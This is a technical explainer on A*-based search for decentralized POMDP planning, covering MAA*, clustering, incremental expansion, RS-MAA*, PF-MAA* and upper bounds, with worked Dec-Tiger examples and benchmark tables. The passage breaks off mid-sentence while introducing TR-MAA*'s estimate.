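Exact heuristic search uses A*, a general search algorithm that decides which partial solution to extend next by estimating future reward. This estimate is the heuristic, whereas the heuristics in MBDP are rules of thumb. If the estimate is admissible, meaning it is never lower than what the team can obtain, A* returns a team-optimal joint policy. Szer and colleagues applied A* to Dec-POMDPs in 2005 and called the resulting algorithm multi-agent A* (MAA*).

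MAA* plans forward from the start distribution, so it never builds plans for situations that the team can't reach.

### Searching through partial joint policies

MAA* searches a tree of partial joint policies. Each one specifies what every agent does during the first t steps, whatever it observes. Its children add one more step, with an action for each agent after each possible observation history. The search ranks a partial joint policy φ by

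F(φ) = V(φ) + H(φ)

V(φ) is the exact expected reward over the steps that φ covers, and H(φ) is the heuristic estimate for the remaining steps. A complete joint policy has no remaining steps, so its F is its true value. The search goes as follows:

1. List every joint action for the first step as a partial joint policy.
2. Take the entry with the highest F.
3. If it is complete, return it and stop.
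4. Otherwise, replace it with its children and go back to step 2.

Once the search has found a complete joint policy, it can also delete every entry whose F is no higher than that policy's value.

For example, in Dec-Tiger with a horizon of two, a simple heuristic assumes that the agents will see the true state at every later step. Under this assumption, both agents would open the treasure door at the second step for a reward of 20, so H is 20 for every first joint action.

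| First joint action | V | H | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both listen | −2 | 20 | 18 |
| Both open the same door | −15 | 20 | 5 |
| One listens, one opens a door | −46 | 20 | −26 |
| They open different doors | −100 | 20 | −80 |

MAA* extends "both listen" first. Each agent needs one of three actions for each of two sounds, which gives 3⁴ = 81 complete joint policies. In the best of them, both agents listen again, for a total of −4. The estimate of 18 was 22 too high because the agents don't know where the tiger is, so their best second step earns −2 instead of 20.

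The search can't stop yet, because opening the left door together and opening the right door together both have an F of 5. MAA* extends both, and their 162 children are worth at most −17. All other first actions have an F below −4, so MAA* never extends them. It has evaluated 9 + 81 + 162 = 252 joint policies, the same number that Szer and colleagues report. Brute force would evaluate 729.

### Why the answer is optimal

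Koops (2024), in *A* Algorithms for Dec-POMDPs*, gives a short proof. Suppose the complete joint policy π̂ has reached the top of the list, and let π be any other complete joint policy. The search only ever replaces an entry with all of its children, so the list must still contain either π itself or a partial joint policy φ that π extends. Therefore

V(π̂) = F(π̂) ≥ F(φ) ≥ V(π)

The first inequality holds because π̂ is at the top of the list, and the second because the heuristic is admissible. Without admissibility, the search could return a poor policy. If H in the example were −20 after both agents listen, that entry's F would be −22. MAA* would then extend the two door-opening entries first, find a policy with value −17 and return it.

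By the same reasoning, the highest F on the list is always an upper bound on the optimal value, so even a search that runs out of time yields a bound useful for judging other planners' results.

### Estimates that are never too low

The usual way to build an admissible heuristic is to give the agents more information than they have. A better-informed team can always ignore the extra information, so its best value can't be lower than the real team's. The better-informed problem is also often much easier to solve.

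Oliehoek and colleagues describe three heuristics of this kind. The table shows each heuristic's estimate of the total reward for two-step Dec-Tiger after both agents listen.

| Heuristic | What agents would know at each later step | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Q_MDP | The true state | 18 |
| Q_POMDP | Everyone's observations so far | 10.8 |
| Q_BG | Their own observations, and everyone else's one step late | −4 |
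| (True value) | Only their own observations | −4 |

Q_POMDP is computed as if the agents pooled their observations. They hear the same side with probability 0.745, and opening the other door together is then worth about 17.9. Otherwise, their observations cancel out and they listen again. The total is −2 + 0.745 · 17.9 + 0.255 · (−2) ≈ 10.8. Q_BG is exact here because each agent would receive its partner's observation only after the last decision. Over longer horizons, Q_BG can also be too high, but it never exceeds Q_POMDP.

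Tighter estimates reduce the amount of search but take more work to compute. The work for Q_MDP grows only linearly with the horizon. The number of values stored for Q_POMDP and Q_BG can grow exponentially with the horizon, and computing Q_BG also takes time exponential in the number of observations. On the Mars rover problem, with six actions and eight observations per agent, the observation factor is 6¹⁶, or about 2.8 trillion.

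Szer and colleagues proposed a fourth option, the recursive heuristic. It assumes the agents learn the true state only once, when the partial joint policy ends, and treats the remaining steps as a smaller Dec-POMDP, which is also solved with MAA*. In four-step Dec-Tiger, after both agents listen once, Q_MDP allows a reward of 20 for each of the three remaining steps, so its estimate is −2 + 3 × 20 = 58. Under the recursive heuristic, the team can use the revealed state to open the treasure door once, but must then play two-step Dec-Tiger, which has a value of −4, without being told the state. The estimate is therefore −2 + 20 − 4 = 14. The true value is 4.80.

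All these state-based estimates have the form H(φ) = Σₛ P(s | φ) · h(s), where h(s) is an optimistic value for the remaining steps from state s. The planner can compute h once for each state and remaining horizon, then reuse it throughout the tree.

### The 2005 results

With Q_MDP as the heuristic, Szer and colleagues obtained these results on Dec-Tiger:

| Horizon | Optimal value | All joint policies | Evaluated by MAA* | Longest list |
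|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −4.00 | 729 | 252 | 8 |
| 3 | 5.19 | 4,782,969 | 105,228 | 248 |
| 4 | 4.80 | about 2.06 × 10¹⁴ | 944,512,102 | 19,752 |

At horizon four, MAA* evaluated about one joint policy in 218,000. The longest runs took several hours. Szer and colleagues believed MAA* was the first general exact algorithm to solve the problem at that horizon.

MAA*'s main advantage over dynamic programming was that it used less memory. It can delete a complete joint policy as soon as it has compared it with the best one so far, so it only has to store partial ones. On the broadcast channel, MAA* needed much less memory than dynamic programming, though it didn't necessarily evaluate fewer pairs of policies. It also found the optimal four-step policy within a few minutes, but proving it optimal could take much longer.

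The recursive heuristic halved the number of evaluations on the four-step channel problem, from 33.6 million to 16.8 million, but reduced it by only 7% on four-step Dec-Tiger. The tighter estimate was not enough to reach the next horizon, because most of the work was in the last step.

### Why horizon five was out of reach

At the last step of a four-step problem, each Dec-Tiger agent has eight possible observation histories and three actions for each. That gives 3⁸ = 6,561 choices per agent, so one partial joint policy has 6,561² = 43,046,721 children. At a fifth step, each agent has 16 histories, and the number of children rises to 3³², or about 1.9 × 10¹⁵. Listing the children of one partial joint policy would then take about two million times as many evaluations as the entire four-step search.

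Seuken and Zilberstein concluded in 2008 that MAA* could at best solve problems one horizon step longer than brute force could. For example, in Dec-Tiger, brute force at horizon four has to evaluate 3³⁰ joint policies, and a single last-step expansion in MAA* at horizon five produces nine times as many. MAA* can stop an expansion early if it finds a complete child policy whose value equals the parent's estimate F, but this requires F to be exact.

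Oliehoek and colleagues accept the worst-case calculation but show that a search can often avoid the worst case by treating some observation histories as the same and creating only some of the child nodes.

### One game per step

Both improvements build on generalized MAA* (GMAA*), which treats the choice of the next step as a one-shot *collaborative Bayesian game*. The players are the agents, who all receive the same payoff. Each agent's private information, called its type, is its history so far.

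The partial joint policy φ determines the probability of each combination of histories θ. The payoff Q̂(θ, a) is the expected immediate reward of joint action a plus a heuristic estimate of later rewards. A joint decision rule β assigns an action to each agent for each of its histories, and its value in the game is

V̂(β) = Σ Pr(θ) · Q̂(θ, β(θ))

Each rule β corresponds to one child of φ, and the child's F is V(φ) + V̂(β).

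At the last step the search needs only the best child, so it can use a specialized solver for the game instead of listing all the rules. Kumar and Zilberstein's constraint-based backup method can be used here, since a backup at a single belief amounts to solving a set of these games. Using a specialized solver speeds up the last step by orders of magnitude, but in plain GMAA* the earlier steps still require every child.

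### Merging histories without loss

Suppose both Dec-Tiger agents have listened twice. The table gives the probability of each combination of what they heard, with L for left and R for right.

| Agent 1 heard | Agent 2: LL | Agent 2: LR | Agent 2: RL | Agent 2: RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LL | 0.261 | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.016 |
| LR | 0.047 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.047 |
| RL | 0.047 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.047 |
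| RR | 0.016 | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.261 |

The rows for LR and RL are identical, and the probabilities for the tiger's position also match in every column. An agent that heard left and then right can therefore infer exactly the same things about the tiger and about its partner as one that heard right and then left.

Oliehoek and colleagues call two histories of agent i *probabilistically equivalent* if, for every state s and every combination of the other agents' histories θ₋ᵢ,

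Pr(s, θ₋ᵢ | first history) = Pr(s, θ₋ᵢ | second history)

They prove that the planner can merge such histories without losing value. Whatever policies the other agents follow from then on, the two histories lead to the same multi-agent belief, so any continuation has the same value after either history. If an optimal joint policy uses different continuations after the two histories, the planner can use either continuation for both and the policy remains optimal.

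Merging LR with RL reduces the number of joint decision rules for the third step from 3⁸ = 6,561 to 3⁶ = 729. The savings grow quickly with the number of steps. If both agents listen four times, each agent's 16 histories merge into five groups, one for each possible number of "left" sounds. This reduces the number of joint decision rules for the fifth step from 1.9 × 10¹⁵ to 3¹⁰ = 59,049.

The planner can also merge histories without generating them all first. Equivalent histories stay equivalent after the same action and observation, so the planner can extend each group from the previous step and then look for further merges. Oliehoek and colleagues call this version GMAA*-IC, for incremental clustering.

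Top-down search suits this kind of merging because the partial joint policy already fixes how every agent has acted so far. A bottom-up planner hasn't yet chosen those earlier actions, so it can't compute the probabilities used in the test.

How much clustering helps depends on the problem. On the broadcast channel, all of an agent's histories merge into one at every step, so the search only has to choose a timetable. This is why Oliehoek and colleagues could solve it exactly for 900 steps. In their firefighting problem, two agents choose which of three houses to visit. At horizon five none of their histories merge, so the last game includes all 256 combinations of the two agents' histories.

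### Creating children only when needed

If few histories merge, a partial joint policy can still have an enormous number of children, most of which the search will never extend. GMAA*-ICE adds *incremental expansion*, which creates children one at a time in decreasing order of F.

After creating a child, the planner puts the parent back on the list as a placeholder and lowers its F to the child's, since none of the remaining children can have a higher F. In an example from Oliehoek and colleagues, the root has an F of 7 and its best child has an F of 6, so the root goes back on the list with an F of 6. The search extends the child, whose best child has an F of 4. It then returns to the root and creates the second-best child, with an F of 5.5. It needs to create the root's third child only if the other entries on the list fall below 5.5.

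To produce children in the right order, the planner runs a second A* search inside the one-step game. This inner search fixes the joint action for one combination of histories at a time. Once an agent has an action for one of its histories, it must use that action wherever the history reappears. For combinations not yet considered, the search computes an upper bound as if the agents knew one another's histories and could choose the best joint action for each combination separately.

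GMAA*-ICE extends the same partial joint policies in the same order as GMAA*-IC, so it keeps the optimality guarantee. If it ends up having to generate all the children, the inner search makes it slower than GMAA*-IC. The inner search also has to keep entries that an ordinary A* search would delete, because they may lead to the second-best or tenth-best child.

The table shows the effect on Dec-Tiger, using Q_BG, with limits of one hour and two gigabytes.

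| Horizon | GMAA* | With clustering | With clustering and incremental expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 563 s | 0.27 s | 0.01 s or less |
| 5 | Out of memory | 21 s | 0.02 s |
| 6 | Out of reach | Out of memory | 46 s |
| 7 | Out of reach | Out of reach | Out of time |

Clustering made horizon five solvable in 2009, and incremental expansion extended this to horizon six in 2011. On the firefighting problem with horizon four, where clustering barely helps, incremental expansion cut the running time from 951 seconds to one second.

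These times exclude computing the heuristic, which took from under a second to several hours. The heuristic was also hard to store. Q_BG can be represented as a value for each joint history or as vectors like those in dynamic programming, but the number of histories grows towards the end of the horizon and the number of vectors grows towards the beginning. Oliehoek and colleagues combined the two, using histories for the early steps and vectors for the late ones. Even so, on most of their benchmarks the heuristic, not the search, prevented them from solving longer horizons.

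### Smaller steps and recursive estimates

In 2023, Koops, Jansen and colleagues, in *Recursive Small-Step Multi-Agent A*, for Dec-POMDPs*, introduced RS-MAA*, which changes both the tree and the heuristic.

In the new tree, each child adds a single action for one agent after one history or group of histories, so a Dec-Tiger entry never has more than three children. The tree is also much deeper. Without clustering, a complete five-step joint policy is 62 levels deep, one for each of the 31 nodes in each agent's policy tree, compared with five levels in MAA*.

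The deeper tree helps if the heuristic can rule out a bad choice early. After both agents listen, MAA* creates 81 children for the second step. If "open the left door after hearing left" already looks poor for agent 1, the small-step search can drop it without creating the 27 children that include it. In the best case, the search takes time exponential in the horizon instead of doubly exponential. With a loose heuristic, it can be worse than MAA*. Koops points out that if both searches use the same heuristic and F never rises from parent to child, the small-step search must also extend every MAA* entry whose F is above the optimal value, as well as the intermediate entries.

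RS-MAA* therefore needs tight estimates, which it gets from a new recursive heuristic. This assumes that the agents share their observations from the first d steps and nothing after that. For a partial joint policy that covers at least d steps, the estimate is

Q_d(φ) = V_d(φ) + Σ Pr(τ) · V*(b_τ, h − d)

V_d(φ) is the expected reward over the first d steps, τ is a joint observation history of length d, and b_τ is the belief the agents would share after τ. V* is the best value the team could get from that belief over the remaining h − d steps, keeping any actions that φ already specifies for those steps. Each V* term is the value of a smaller Dec-POMDP, which RS-MAA* solves by calling itself.

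A smaller d gives a tighter estimate but leaves longer subproblems, and with d = 0 the subproblem would be the original problem. On Dec-Tiger at horizon eight, the search took 3,355 seconds with d = 1 and two seconds with d = 3. Sharing the first three observations adds little to the estimate for later steps, because those observations become irrelevant once an agent has opened a door and the problem has reset. Q_BG assumes that agents share observations throughout the horizon, which makes it much too optimistic.

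RS-MAA* can stop a subproblem before solving it completely, because each one is an A* search and the highest F on its list is always an upper bound. It normally stops after 200 entries and uses that bound, which keeps the overall estimate admissible. It also stores results for reuse, since the same combination of belief and remaining horizon often recurs.

Clustering is still essential. At horizon seven on Dec-Tiger, RS-MAA* took two seconds with clustering and ran out of memory without it. *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A\** (Koops, Junges and Jansen, 2024) also uses small-step search but gives up the optimality guarantee to reach longer horizons.

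### From horizon 6 to horizon 12

RS-MAA* solved Dec-Tiger at horizon 12 in 762 seconds. The optimal value is 20.763, which is four times the optimal value for three steps. The team can therefore do no better than repeat the three-step policy of listening twice and then acting on the result. The other values follow the same pattern:

| Horizon | Optimal value | Equal to the sum of optimal values for |
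|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10.382 | 3 + 3 steps |
| 7 | 9.994 | 3 + 4 steps |
| 8 | 12.217 | 3 + 5 steps |
| 9 | 15.572 | 3 + 3 + 3 steps |
| 10 | 15.184 | 3 + 3 + 4 steps |
| 11 | 17.408 | 3 + 3 + 5 steps |
| 12 | 20.763 | 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 steps |

Joining shorter policies together could have produced these policies, but proving them optimal required an exact search. The pattern also makes the record weaker evidence of long-range planning, because in Dec-Tiger the team never gains by coordinating over more than five steps at a time.

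Koops and colleagues compared RS-MAA* with GMAA*-ICE on the same computer, with limits of one hour and 16 gigabytes. The table gives the longest horizon each solved with the main settings tested.

| Problem | GMAA*-ICE | RS-MAA* |
|---|---|---|
| Dec-Tiger | 6 | 12 |
| Firefighting, three houses | 7 | 6 |
| Firefighting, four houses | 3 | 4 |
| Small grid, two observations | 4 | 6 |
| 3 × 3 grid | 5 | 6 |
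| Box pushing | 4 | 4 |
| Mars rovers | 4 | 9 |
| Assigning hotel customers | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Recycling robots | 80 | 1,500 |
| Broadcast channel | 500 | 500 |

Part of the improvement may come from the setup. Koops and colleagues could not find the exact GMAA*-ICE configuration from 2013 in the available software, and Oliehoek and colleagues had already reached horizon six on the small grid, rather than four. The gains on Dec-Tiger and the rovers are harder to attribute to the setup, because RS-MAA* also went well beyond the 2013 result on Dec-Tiger, and Q_BG requires too much computation on the rovers at any horizon.

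In all three problems with horizons in the hundreds or thousands, the number of history groups stays constant as the horizon grows. Their long horizons result from this structure, so they are weak evidence of how an exact planner would handle a typical 500-step problem.

### Teams that can sometimes communicate

RS-MAA* is designed for agents that can share their observations only through ordinary actions. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* extends it to teams that are sometimes in contact, such as aircraft and boats evacuating patients while an opponent jams their signals. Whether an agent can communicate may depend on the state and the team's actions. Agents in contact pool their histories on a shared "blackboard" and choose actions together, while the others rely on their own histories.

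The extended algorithm, RS-SDA*, searches for a joint policy that combines local rules for agents out of contact with joint rules for agents in contact. Its heuristic weights the values of the two cases by their probabilities. For the joint rules, the planner can use dynamic programming over shared beliefs, as in a single-agent POMDP. The resulting policy is still optimal for the given model of communication.

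| Problem | Horizon | No communication | Partial | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 10 | 15.18 | 34.72 | 60.51 |
| Firefighting, three houses | 5 | −7.07 | −7.07 | −6.98 |
| Box pushing | 5 | 107.73 | 109.09 | 109.09 |
| Medical evacuation | 7 | 3.27 | 6.36 | 6.62 |

An exact planner can measure how much value a communication link adds. Occasional contact recovers 96% of the value of full communication in the evacuation problem but adds nothing in the firefighting problem.

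Partial communication can make planning easier or harder. Ten-step Tiger took 271 seconds without communication and less than a second with it. In one version of the rover problem, where the rovers can communicate at survey sites, planning time for six steps rose from 4 to 143 seconds, although the optimal value stayed the same. The joint part of the policy can require a decision for every joint history. After eight observations in Tiger, there can be up to 65,536 such decisions before clustering, compared with 512 for two agents acting separately.

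### Where exact search still stops

Box pushing remains difficult. With its standard settings, RS-MAA* runs out of memory at horizon five, including in the 2026 experiments. But Koops and colleagues solved that horizon in six seconds by sharing the first two observations instead of the first three, so settings can matter as much as the algorithm.

Three-house firefighting is hard for a different reason. Its histories don't merge at horizon five, and RS-MAA* repeatedly encounters this five-step problem when it computes estimates for longer horizons. It took 281 seconds to solve six steps and ran out of memory at seven. GMAA*-ICE solved seven steps in 33 seconds with Q_MDP, the loosest of the heuristics. With four houses, RS-MAA* solved the problem only up to horizon four.

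Planners that allow a small error reach longer horizons on the two grid problems, the rovers problem, and box pushing. FB-HSVI, an ε-optimal method, reaches horizon 10 on all four with an error of at most 0.01.

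## What do faster top-down searches give up?

On the harder benchmarks, exact A* runs out of time or memory between four and twelve steps. Other top-down planners reach 50 or 100 steps on the same problems. They keep most of A*, including its estimates of future reward, but their changes invalidate its optimality proof, so the policies they find are not guaranteed to be optimal.

### Where the proof breaks

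The proof that A* finds an optimal joint policy relies on three facts, and each common shortcut makes one of them false. First, the search tree contains an optimal joint policy. Second, until the search returns that policy, the list holds either the policy or a partial joint policy that leads to it. Third, F never underestimates the value of the best joint policy that an entry can lead to.

| Shortcut | What goes wrong in the proof |
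|---|---|
| Keep only the k best children of each entry | The list may never receive the partial joint policy that leads to the optimum |
| Cap the list | The list receives that partial joint policy, but the search may delete it before extending it |
| Multiply the estimate by a weight below 1 | F can be lower than the value of the best joint policy that extends the entry |
| Let agents remember only their last few observations | The tree may not contain an optimal joint policy |

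The last shortcut weakens the optimality argument the least. If it is the only change, A* still returns the best joint policy among those with limited memory.

### Look or wait

A two-step problem shows how a search can lose almost all the achievable reward by keeping only one child node. Two states are equally likely, and each has a different correct door. At the first step, the team either looks or waits. Looking earns a reward of −1 and reveals the state to both agents, while waiting earns 0 and reveals nothing. At the second step, both agents choose a door. The team earns +10 if both choose correctly and −10 otherwise.

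Looking is worth −1 + 10 = 9. After waiting, the agents can only guess together, which is worth 0. But Q_MDP assumes that the agents will see the state at the second step whatever they do at the first, so it estimates the remaining reward at 10 in both cases:

| First step | V | H | F | Best true total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look | −1 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Wait | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

A search that keeps only the child with the highest F keeps "wait" and earns 0. Full A* with the same heuristic also extends "wait" first, but it keeps "look" on its list with an F of 9. When it finds that the best complete policy extending "wait" is worth 0, it goes back to "look" and returns the policy worth 9.

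Keeping two children would solve this problem, but no fixed k is enough in general. If the team had k different ways to wait, all with the same reward, those would fill all k places. A better estimate would help more than a larger k. Q_POMDP, which assumes only that agents pool their observations, gives "wait" an F of 0 because there are no observations to pool. Even a one-child search then chooses to look.

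Koops explains why Q_MDP suits this kind of search badly. It assumes that the agents will soon know everything, so it counts the penalty for gathering information but not the benefit. Q_POMDP has the same defect for communication. It assumes that agents already share what they have seen, so it counts no benefit from sending a message.

### One pass forward

Emery-Montemerlo and colleagues introduced the one-child search, known as a *forward sweep*, for Dec-POMDPs in 2004. The planner solves the one-step game for the first step, fixes the answer, and repeats this for each later step up to the horizon. In *Q-Value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2007), Oliehoek and Vlassis showed that this method and MAA* differ only in how many children they add to the list. MAA* adds all of them, while the forward sweep adds one, so its list never holds more than one joint policy. They also suggested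 adding the k best children, a compromise that later work calls k-GMAA*.

*Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* proves that the forward sweep returns an optimal joint policy if the games use Q* as their payoffs. Q* is the expected rewards from each joint history onwards when the team follows an optimal joint policy.

Q* is hard to compute. A planner for a single agent can compute such values backwards from the last step, but for a team, the best decisions at a later step depend on how likely each combination of histories is, which depends on what the agents did earlier. The planner would therefore need the start of the optimal joint policy to compute the values it uses to find that policy. Oliehoek and Vlassis conjecture that computing Q* may take as much work as checking every joint policy.

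In practice, a forward sweep uses estimated rewards, and how much value it loses depends on how those estimates rank the choices. In Dec-Tiger, Q_MDP estimates 20 for each remaining step, whatever the agents do now. Because this adds the same amount to every option, the sweep picks the highest immediate reward at each step. Over four steps, the agents listen twice, use what they heard to act at the third step for an expected reward of 9.19, and listen again at the fourth, for a total of 3.19. Under the optimal policy, which is worth 4.80, they listen three times and open a door only if all three sounds agree. To find that policy, the planner has to pass up the 9.19 at the third step.

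Limiting the number of children doesn't shrink each one-step game, whose number of histories still grows exponentially. Emery-Montemerlo and colleagues dealt with this by discarding or merging unlikely histories and by solving the games approximately, improving one agent's choices at a time. Each of these approximations can further reduce solution quality.

### Shrinking the estimate

Another way to finish sooner is to multiply the estimate by a weight w between 0 and 1:

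F(φ) = V(φ) + w · H(φ)

Szer and colleagues mentioned this option in 2005. When the estimates are positive, it favours entries that already cover many steps, because less of their F comes from the estimate. So the search reaches a complete joint policy sooner.

In the look-or-wait problem, a weight of 0.5 gives "look" an F of 4 and "wait" an F of 5. The search extends "wait" first, finds a complete policy worth only 0, and goes back to "look". With a weight of 0.05, F is −0.5 for "look" and 0.5 for "wait". The search again extends "wait" first, but the resulting policy's value of 0 now exceeds the F of "look", so the search stops without going back to "look". The same happens with any weight below 0.1.

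The A* proof still yields something here. Let π̂ be the policy that the search returns, π* an optimal one, and φ the entry on the list that leads to π*. If H was admissible before the weighting, then

V(π*) ≤ V(φ) + H(φ) ≤ V(π̂) + (1 − w) · H(φ)

so the loss is at most (1 − w) · H(φ). This is rarely much comfort over a long horizon. In 100-step Dec-Tiger, Q_MDP can estimate 1,980 for the steps after the first. Even with a weight of 0.9, the permitted loss could be as high as 198, more than the whole value of the best known policy.

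### PF-MAA*: short memories

Koops and colleagues combined two of the shortcuts, limited memory and a capped list, in a 2024 planner called PF-MAA* (policy-finding multi-agent A*). Like RS-MAA*, it fixes one action at a time, but it searches only for policies in which each agent's action depends on the time step and the agent's last few observations. With two or three observations in this *sliding window*, the number of cases per step stops growing with the horizon. In box pushing, which has five possible observations, an agent plans for at most 5³ = 125 windows of three at each step.

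The planner then merges windows where this loses nothing further. The test resembles the one for full histories, but it is more complicated because the agent forgets older observations. Suppose there are three possible observations, X, Y and Z, and each window holds two. Even if XY and XZ lead to the same belief about the state and the partner, merging them may lose more information. If the agent next observes Y, its window becomes YY in the first case and ZY in the second, so the planner would have to merge those too. But YY also covers the history YYY, and ZY also covers YZY, and those two histories may lead to different beliefs.

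PF-MAA* therefore merges two windows only if their beliefs match and continue to match as the oldest observations are dropped one by one. It also requires this of every other window that ends in the same recent observations. In effect, it shortens the window wherever the older observations make no difference. Koops and colleagues prove that the best joint policy with merged windows is as good as the best with unmerged ones.

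The table shows the largest number of cases for one agent at one step, using windows of three and a good ten-step policy.

| Problem | All windows | Windows that can occur | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 grid | 729 | 111 | 9 |
| Mars rovers | 512 | 38 | 34 |
| Box pushing | 125 | 30 | 30 |
| Dec-Tiger | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Broadcast channel | 8 | 8 | 1 |

Merging histories doesn't help on Dec-Tiger when agents remember only a window of recent observations, although merging full histories works very well there. Hearing "left, then right" is equivalent to hearing "right, then left" for an agent with full memory, but not for one with a window, because the order determines which sound it forgets first.

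### PF-MAA*: pruning the list

Even with short memories, ordinary A* would spend too long on the early steps. As a partial joint policy grows, actual rewards replace optimistic estimates, so its F usually falls. The search therefore keeps returning to shorter policies whose F is high only because most of it is still an optimistic estimate.

PF-MAA* gives itself a budget of L extensions per time step and deletes entries that fall behind. It still takes the entry with the highest F, but extends it only if its *progress* is at least N, the number of entries extended so far. For n agents, progress is

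prog(φ) = σ · L + i · L/n + c + p · (L/n − C)

Here σ is the number of steps for which φ is complete, and i is the number of agents for which φ is also complete at the following step. The next agent has C windows or merged groups at that step, and φ gives actions for c of them, whose total probability is p.

Suppose there are two agents, the budget is 1,000 per step, and an entry covers four full steps. At the fifth step, agent 1 is finished and agent 2 has actions for three of its eight windows, which have a combined probability of 0.4. The entry's progress is 4,000 + 500 + 3 + 0.4 · 492 = 4,699.8. The search extends the entry if it reaches the top of the list after 4,699 extensions, but deletes it if it gets there after 4,700.

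The formula includes the probability p because when an entry has settled only unlikely cases, most of its F is still an optimistic estimate. The separate term c ensures that each added action raises progress by at least 1, provided L is at least n times the number of windows. The new children of an extended entry can therefore survive the next check, so the list never runs out of usable entries and the search finds a complete joint policy within h · L extensions. For h = 100 steps and a budget of L = 1,000, that is 100,000 extensions.

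This guarantees that the search finishes, but not the quality of the result. Unlike k-GMAA*, which immediately discards all but k children, PF-MAA* adds every child and can use more of its budget where several actions look equally good.

### PF-MAA*: loose estimates

A capped search needs a different kind of estimate from an exact search. Exact A* can overrate a bad entry at first without harm, because it can return to the better one later. PF-MAA* may have discarded the better one by then, so its estimates need to rank good entries above bad ones at each stage, even if they are far too high for both.

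PF-MAA* therefore treats the next two or three steps as a small Dec-POMDP, in which agents have to act on their own observations, and adds a rough estimate for the later steps. One version assumes the highest possible reward at every later step. The other uses the MDP value, which is what the team would get if it could see the state from then on. To estimate the last 99 steps of a 100-step problem, for example, it might treat the first three as a Dec-POMDP and take the value of the other 96 from an MDP. It does all of this offline, before the team acts.

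In the look-or-wait problem, two steps of careful planning are enough to give "look" 9 and "wait" 0. Both versions of the estimate are still admissible, so PF-MAA* loses its guarantee only because of its short windows and pruning.

Changing the estimate matters a lot on some problems. On 100-step box pushing, PF-MAA* found a policy worth 1,864.5 with plain Q_MDP and one worth 2,433.5 with the new estimates. A set of quick runs that took nine seconds in total had already reached 2,431.4.

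### Wins and losses

The next table compares PF-MAA* with the best policy from two other planners. FB-HSVI is an ε-optimal method, and GA-FSC is a genetic algorithm that searches through finite-state controllers. The last column is the lowest upper bound that Koops and colleagues obtained on the value of any joint policy.

| Problem | Horizon | PF-MAA* | Best of the others | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
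| Dec-Tiger | 8 | 8.36 | 12.22 | 12.22 |
| Dec-Tiger | 100 | 170.91 | 170.90 | 206.44 |
| Box pushing | 100 | 2,433.5 | 2,420.3 | 2,453.4 |
| 2 × 2 grid | 50 | 37.46 | 40.49 | 47.21 |
| Mars rovers | 100 | 234.06 | 249.92 | 265.73 |

PF-MAA* found the best box-pushing policies known at the time for every tested horizon of 10 or more. Its largest relative loss in the table is on eight-step Dec-Tiger, one of the smallest problems.

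There, the optimal policy has a three-step part and a five-step part. In the five-step part, each agent listens four times, then opens a door if at least three of the four sounds agree and otherwise listens again. This part has a value of 7.03. An agent that remembers only three sounds can't do this, because if it remembers "left, left, right", it can't tell whether the four sounds were split three to one or two to two.

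The short window explains only part of the loss. The four-step policy that opens only after three matching sounds fits in a window of three, and following it twice is worth about 9.61. The window therefore accounts for at most 2.61 of the 3.86 lost. The search lost the rest, at least 1.25, by missing better policies that the window allowed.

More memory can make the result worse. On 100-step Dec-Tiger, with two steps of careful planning, PF-MAA* found a policy worth 169.30 using windows of two observations and one worth 15.43 using windows of three. The longer window allows every policy that the shorter one does, and its search had ten times the budget. But that search had many more choices to make, and the estimate led it to bad ones. Planning three steps carefully raised the value to 170.91.

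The rover result seems to have a similar cause. Koops and colleagues suspect that the search space is too large. When they merged windows more aggressively, grouping unlikely ones without requiring equal beliefs, the value rose from 234.06 to 243.97. Sinha and colleagues have since reached 253.93 with agents that have only three memory states. In their comparison of memory sizes, agents that react only to their latest observation earn 252.63, although another of their tables attributes that figure to agents with two memory states. PF-MAA*'s windows can easily represent policies this simple, so forgetting does not explain its lower value on this problem. Its original value of 234.06 is at least 7.8% below the optimum and, given the upper bound, at most 11.9% below.

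### Why the small grid is hard

In the 2 × 2 grid problem, two agents earn a reward whenever they are in the same cell, but each sees only which column it is in. The problem has just 16 states, but according to Koops and colleagues, PF-MAA* has trouble with it because the best policies for long horizons require actions that are worse in the short run.

At 50 steps, GA-FSC's policy is better by 3.03, or about 0.06 per step. Suppose this improvement required giving up 0.3 at the start. The team would recover the loss after five steps and come out ahead over the other 45. A planner that looks only three steps ahead would weigh a loss of 0.3 against a gain of at most 0.18, so it would reject the trade at every step.

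The rough estimate for later steps can't correct this, because it assumes the agents can see the state. If they could, they would meet quickly and stay together, earning almost 1 per step. They would earn 48.81 over 50 steps and 98.81 over 100, so a poor starting position would lose them only slightly more than one step's reward, however long the horizon. The estimate therefore barely distinguishes between positions whose differences matter a great deal to agents who can't see each other.

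The obvious remedy, looking further ahead, is computationally demanding on this grid. Few histories lead to the same belief, so the planner can seldom reuse an earlier calculation. At 50 steps, the three more thorough configurations ran out of their 16 gigabytes of memory, and only the quick ones returned a policy.

### Upper bounds from revealing the state

Only an upper bound can show that a policy worth 2,433.5 on box pushing is close to the best possible. Such bounds are hard to obtain even for one agent. *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs* (2025) explains that an upper bound has to hold for every policy, whereas finding a good policy requires only one success.

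Any admissible heuristic gives an upper bound on the optimal value, but tight heuristics take too much computation at long horizons because the number of beliefs the team might reach grows with the horizon. Koops and colleagues found that RS-MAA* could not produce a bound for box pushing beyond horizon 10 or for the small grid beyond horizon 6. Q_MDP can be computed at any horizon, but its bound is usually much too high.

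TR-MAA* (terminal reward multi-agent A*) uses an estimate that assumes the agents learn the true state every few steps and have to rely on their own observations in between. Like the other estimates that give the team extra information, this one is admissible.

Revealing the state also stops the beliefs from multiplying. After each reveal, the team knows the state, so the next stretch has only as many possible starting beliefs as there are states. The planner solves a short Dec-POMDP from each one and uses the resulting values as final rewards for the preceding stretch. For a horizon of 100 steps with a reveal every five, it needs values for 99, 94, 89, and so on down to 4 remaining steps. The computation grows only slightly faster than linearly with the horizon.

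A small delay makes the bound tighter. Instead of revealing the state immediately, TR-MAA* first lets the agents pool their observations and choose one joint action, and only then tells them the state. If b is their shared belief and m steps remain, the estimate is

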